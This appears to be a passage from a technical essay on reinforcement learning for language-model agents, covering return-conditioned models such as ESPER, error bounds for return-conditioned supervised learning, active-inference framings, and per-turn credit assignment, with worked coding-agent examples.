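Developers who train by policy gradient apply Levine's correction automatically. They run the agent in the real environment, which supplies observations at their true rates, and they train only on the action tokens. Masking the other tokens out of the loss has the same effect as fixing the dynamics.

However, holding the dynamics fixed doesn't help an agent learn what they are. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) defines reinforcement learning as learning to control an unknown system. It argues that Levine's framing clearly falls short because an agent needs to try some actions in order to learn about the system, and a bonus for random actions is a poor substitute for such exploration.

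### Return-conditioned models in random environments

The Decision Transformer and similar models have the same weakness because they condition on a requested return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) demonstrates this with a three-action game. One action always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but has an average return of −2.5. The third is a gamble that never earns exactly 1. In data from random play, two thirds of the episodes that earned 1 came from the safe action and one third from the losing gamble. A model that has learned these proportions perfectly therefore earns 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5 = −0.17 on average when we request a return of 1. More data doesn't help, because the model has already learned the proportions correctly.

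"You Can't Count on Luck" proves that a model trained to predict actions from the goal an episode reached can reliably achieve that goal only if knowing the episode reached it gives no extra information about how the environment behaved. An episode's return usually doesn't meet this condition, but the average return of the behaviour in the episode can.

The paper's method, ESPER, sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. One network assigns the clusters, and another predicts the environment's next state using the cluster as an extra input. Training penalises the first network whenever the cluster improves that prediction, so the clusters can't separate lucky episodes from unlucky ones. The clusters must still help predict the agent's actions. ESPER then labels each episode with the average return of its cluster and trains a return-conditioned model on those labels. In the example with A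 and B, the clusters would ideally be A with an average of 1 and B with an average of 0, so requesting a return of 1 would always lead to A.

The table compares ESPER with a Decision Transformer and conservative Q-learning (CQL), the value-based method from the earlier experiments. The best possible average score is 1 on every task.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
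| Gambling game | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048, a puzzle with random tiles | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Return conditioning fell short on all three tasks, though it still beat CQL at Connect Four. The scores average only three training runs, and the tasks are games rather than text. But the failure in the gambling game follows from arithmetic, and a language model trained on transcripts marked "success" could fail the same way.

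Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when the method is safe. Let H be the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. Let ε be the largest chance, at any step, that the environment departs from a fixed rule, and let α be the smallest share of recorded episodes from any starting state that have the requested return. If the request also falls by each reward as the agent earns it, the average return is at most

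ε (1/α + 2) H²

below the requested return. With ten steps, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.1, the shortfall is at most 1.2. If only one recorded episode in a thousand has the requested return, the limit rises to about 100, which is useless because no episode can earn more than 10. In a fully deterministic environment, the shortfall is zero as long as the data contain the requested return.

A pass-or-fail reward removes the incentive to gamble, but conditioning on success can still perform badly. Suppose the base model's coding agent guesses at a repair 80% of the time and succeeds in 30% of those cases. The other 20% of the time, it reads the code first and succeeds in 80% of cases. Successful guesses then make up 24% of all episodes and successful careful repairs 16%, so an agent conditioned on success guesses 60% of the time. It succeeds 50% of the time, compared with 40% for the base model and 80%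 for an agent that always reads the code. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a similar example and note that conditioning on a different return would not help, because the only possible returns are 0 and 1.

The filtered model is always correct in single-turn mathematics, but conditioning an agent on success doesn't guarantee that it will succeed, because an action that worked once may not work again. Repeating the procedure helps. If we collect new episodes from the conditioned agent and condition again, it reads the code 64% of the time, and 83% after another round. With enough rounds, it would almost always read the code first, and the method would have become reward maximisation.

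### Does an agent need a range of actions?

One critic asked Korbak whether his argument against the policy view still applies when a model queries a search engine or talks to a person during finetuning. In these cases the best behaviour depends on what the environment returns, so matching a distribution over outputs is no longer enough. The critic argued that we then want an optimal policy, not a generative model, and that the systems whose safety matters most will probably act over many steps.

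Korbak agreed that interaction makes the distinction clearer. He replied that one can see a policy as a collection of distributions over actions, one for each state. Each distribution is likely to collapse onto the single best action for its state, which he said is arguably what one wants in reinforcement learning.

I think this concession covers most of what matters for an agent like the one repairing the website. If one command is clearly safer than the alternatives, nobody benefits when the agent occasionally runs another. Anyone who distrusts the reward can still use the penalised optimum, which has a form much like the one for text, with π*(a | h) proportional to π₀(a | h) exp(Q(h, a)/β). But the base model's distribution comes from human text, and how often people write a command is weak evidence about how often an agent should run it here.

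Randomness can still help an agent that can't see its earlier attempts. Gilbert and colleagues treat only the part of a conversation that fits in the context window as the observation. Suppose one of two repairs will work, each is equally likely to be the right one, and the agent's earlier attempts have dropped out of its context. An agent that always picks the same repair has a 50% chance of success, however often it tries. One that picks at random each time has an 87.5% chance of success within three attempts. An agent that remembers its attempts needs at most two, without any randomness, so better memory would usually help more than a more varied policy.

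### Can an agent remain a generative model?

Korbak has also pointed to theories that treat an agent as a generative model from the start. In *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, the agent has a probabilistic model that assigns high probability to the inputs it prefers, and it acts to make its actual inputs match the model. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) builds a more general framework on this idea.

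One approach compares an actual distribution with a target distribution, both covering the agent's inputs, actions and internal representations. The agent minimises KL(actual, target), which accounts for both perception and action. Past inputs are fixed, so the agent can reduce the divergence only by changing its beliefs about them. Future inputs depend on its actions, and *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) notes that the desired distribution becomes relevant here and allows control.

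For the coding agent, perception would mean working out from the test results where the bug probably is, and action would mean editing files so that future test results look like those in the target. If the target includes a model with uncertain beliefs, the agent also has a reason to seek informative inputs, for example by running the tests before editing to reduce its uncertainty about the bug. An ordinary reward can also give it a reason to run the tests first. If two files are equally likely to contain the bug and the agent has one attempt to fix it, guessing succeeds half the time, so running a reliable test that reveals the right file raises the expected reward.

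The result depends heavily on what the target includes. If it includes the environment's true probabilities, they cancel, leaving reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus for actions. In the example with A and B, the agent then chooses A with probability 0.731. Hafner and colleagues suggest leaving those probabilities out, which adds a bonus for varied inputs. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.69 nats, so B is now worth 0.69 instead of 0, and the probability of A falls to 0.576. The agent gambles more often only because the coin makes its inputs more varied. They argue that a target with a richer model of the world would steer the agent away from inherently unpredictable inputs, but such a model is much harder to specify and learn than a reward.

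Describing an agent's objective as a divergence also doesn't protect the agent from collapse. Hafner and colleagues show that plain reward maximisation is another special case of minimising a divergence, with a target that changes along with the agent. They acknowledge that one can trivially describe any system that has settled down as minimising a KL divergence, by taking its actual behaviour as the target. The framework is a way to compare objectives, and the paper includes no experiments. Someone who adopts the framework still has to decide which inputs the agent should prefer and how strongly.

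### Which turn deserves the credit?

Most recent training for agents continues to treat the model as a policy. Zhang and colleagues describe single-turn training as a one-step decision problem, and agent training as a process with many steps in which the model observes only part of the environment's state. In their formulation, an agent can earn a reward for completing the task and smaller rewards for progress, such as passing a unit test. Many experiments still use only the final reward, including those on tool use and coding in *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*.

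With a single final reward, GRPO credits every action in an episode equally, so a successful episode makes all of its actions more probable, including a pointless search or a risky command that happened to do no harm. Giving each turn its own credit should help, but randomness in the environment makes that credit harder to assign than in single-turn text.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success and runs a diagnostic command. Half the time the output identifies the bug, and the chance rises to 90%. The other half the output is misleading, and the chance falls to 30%. The average is 60%, so the command has an advantage of +0.1, but in any one episode the estimated chance changes by +0.4 or −0.2. In single-turn text, with exact values, the change after a token equals the token's advantage. Here the change also depends on which output the command happens to return, so a method that credits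 the turn with the whole change will penalize a good command half the time.

A developer could average out the luck by running the same command several times from the same position, as VinePPO does with partial solutions. This requires an environment that can return to an earlier state. Developers can copy a sandbox, but they can't reset a user who has already read a message. When a reset isn't possible, they need either a critic that predicts the average result of an action or enough episodes for the luck to cancel out.

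Learning from single steps can need far less data than learning from episode totals. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic example. After a good first choice, one action earns 1 point, but it is taken only one time in ten in the recorded data. After a bad first choice, one action earns half a point and is taken half the time. An episode with 3 points needs three of the rare actions after the good choice, with a relative probability of 0.1³ = 0.001, or six of the common ones after the bad choice, with a relative probability of 0.5⁶ = 0.016. Most episodes with 3 points therefore began with the bad choice. A return-conditioned model can identify the good choice only from totals above half the number of steps, and for episodes of 20 steps, it would need on the order of 10 billion recorded episodes to do so. A Bellman method needs only data on what each action earns and where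 it leads.

Experiments so far give this weaker support. In Paster and colleagues' results, CQL's step-by-step values beat return conditioning on two of three tasks and lost on the other. Yuan and Xie's puzzles are a small test of turn-level states in language models. The model made one move per turn and did best when it saw only the current board. A coding agent could similarly receive the current files and test results instead of a long list of past commands. But the puzzle board contains everything that matters, while a repository doesn't record what the user said or which repairs have already failed.

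Yang and colleagues found that nearly all reinforcement learning for language models assigns credit using the total return of each sampled episode. Methods that update one value estimate from the next remain largely unexplored, although some researchers argue that critics, which learn to estimate value, help on long tasks. On single-turn mathematics, assigning credit more accurately to parts of an answer raised scores by only a point or two. The case for more accurate credit is probably stronger for agents, because an episode may contain dozens of turns and one bad command can ruin it. However, critics for such episodes also have to learn how tools and users behave.
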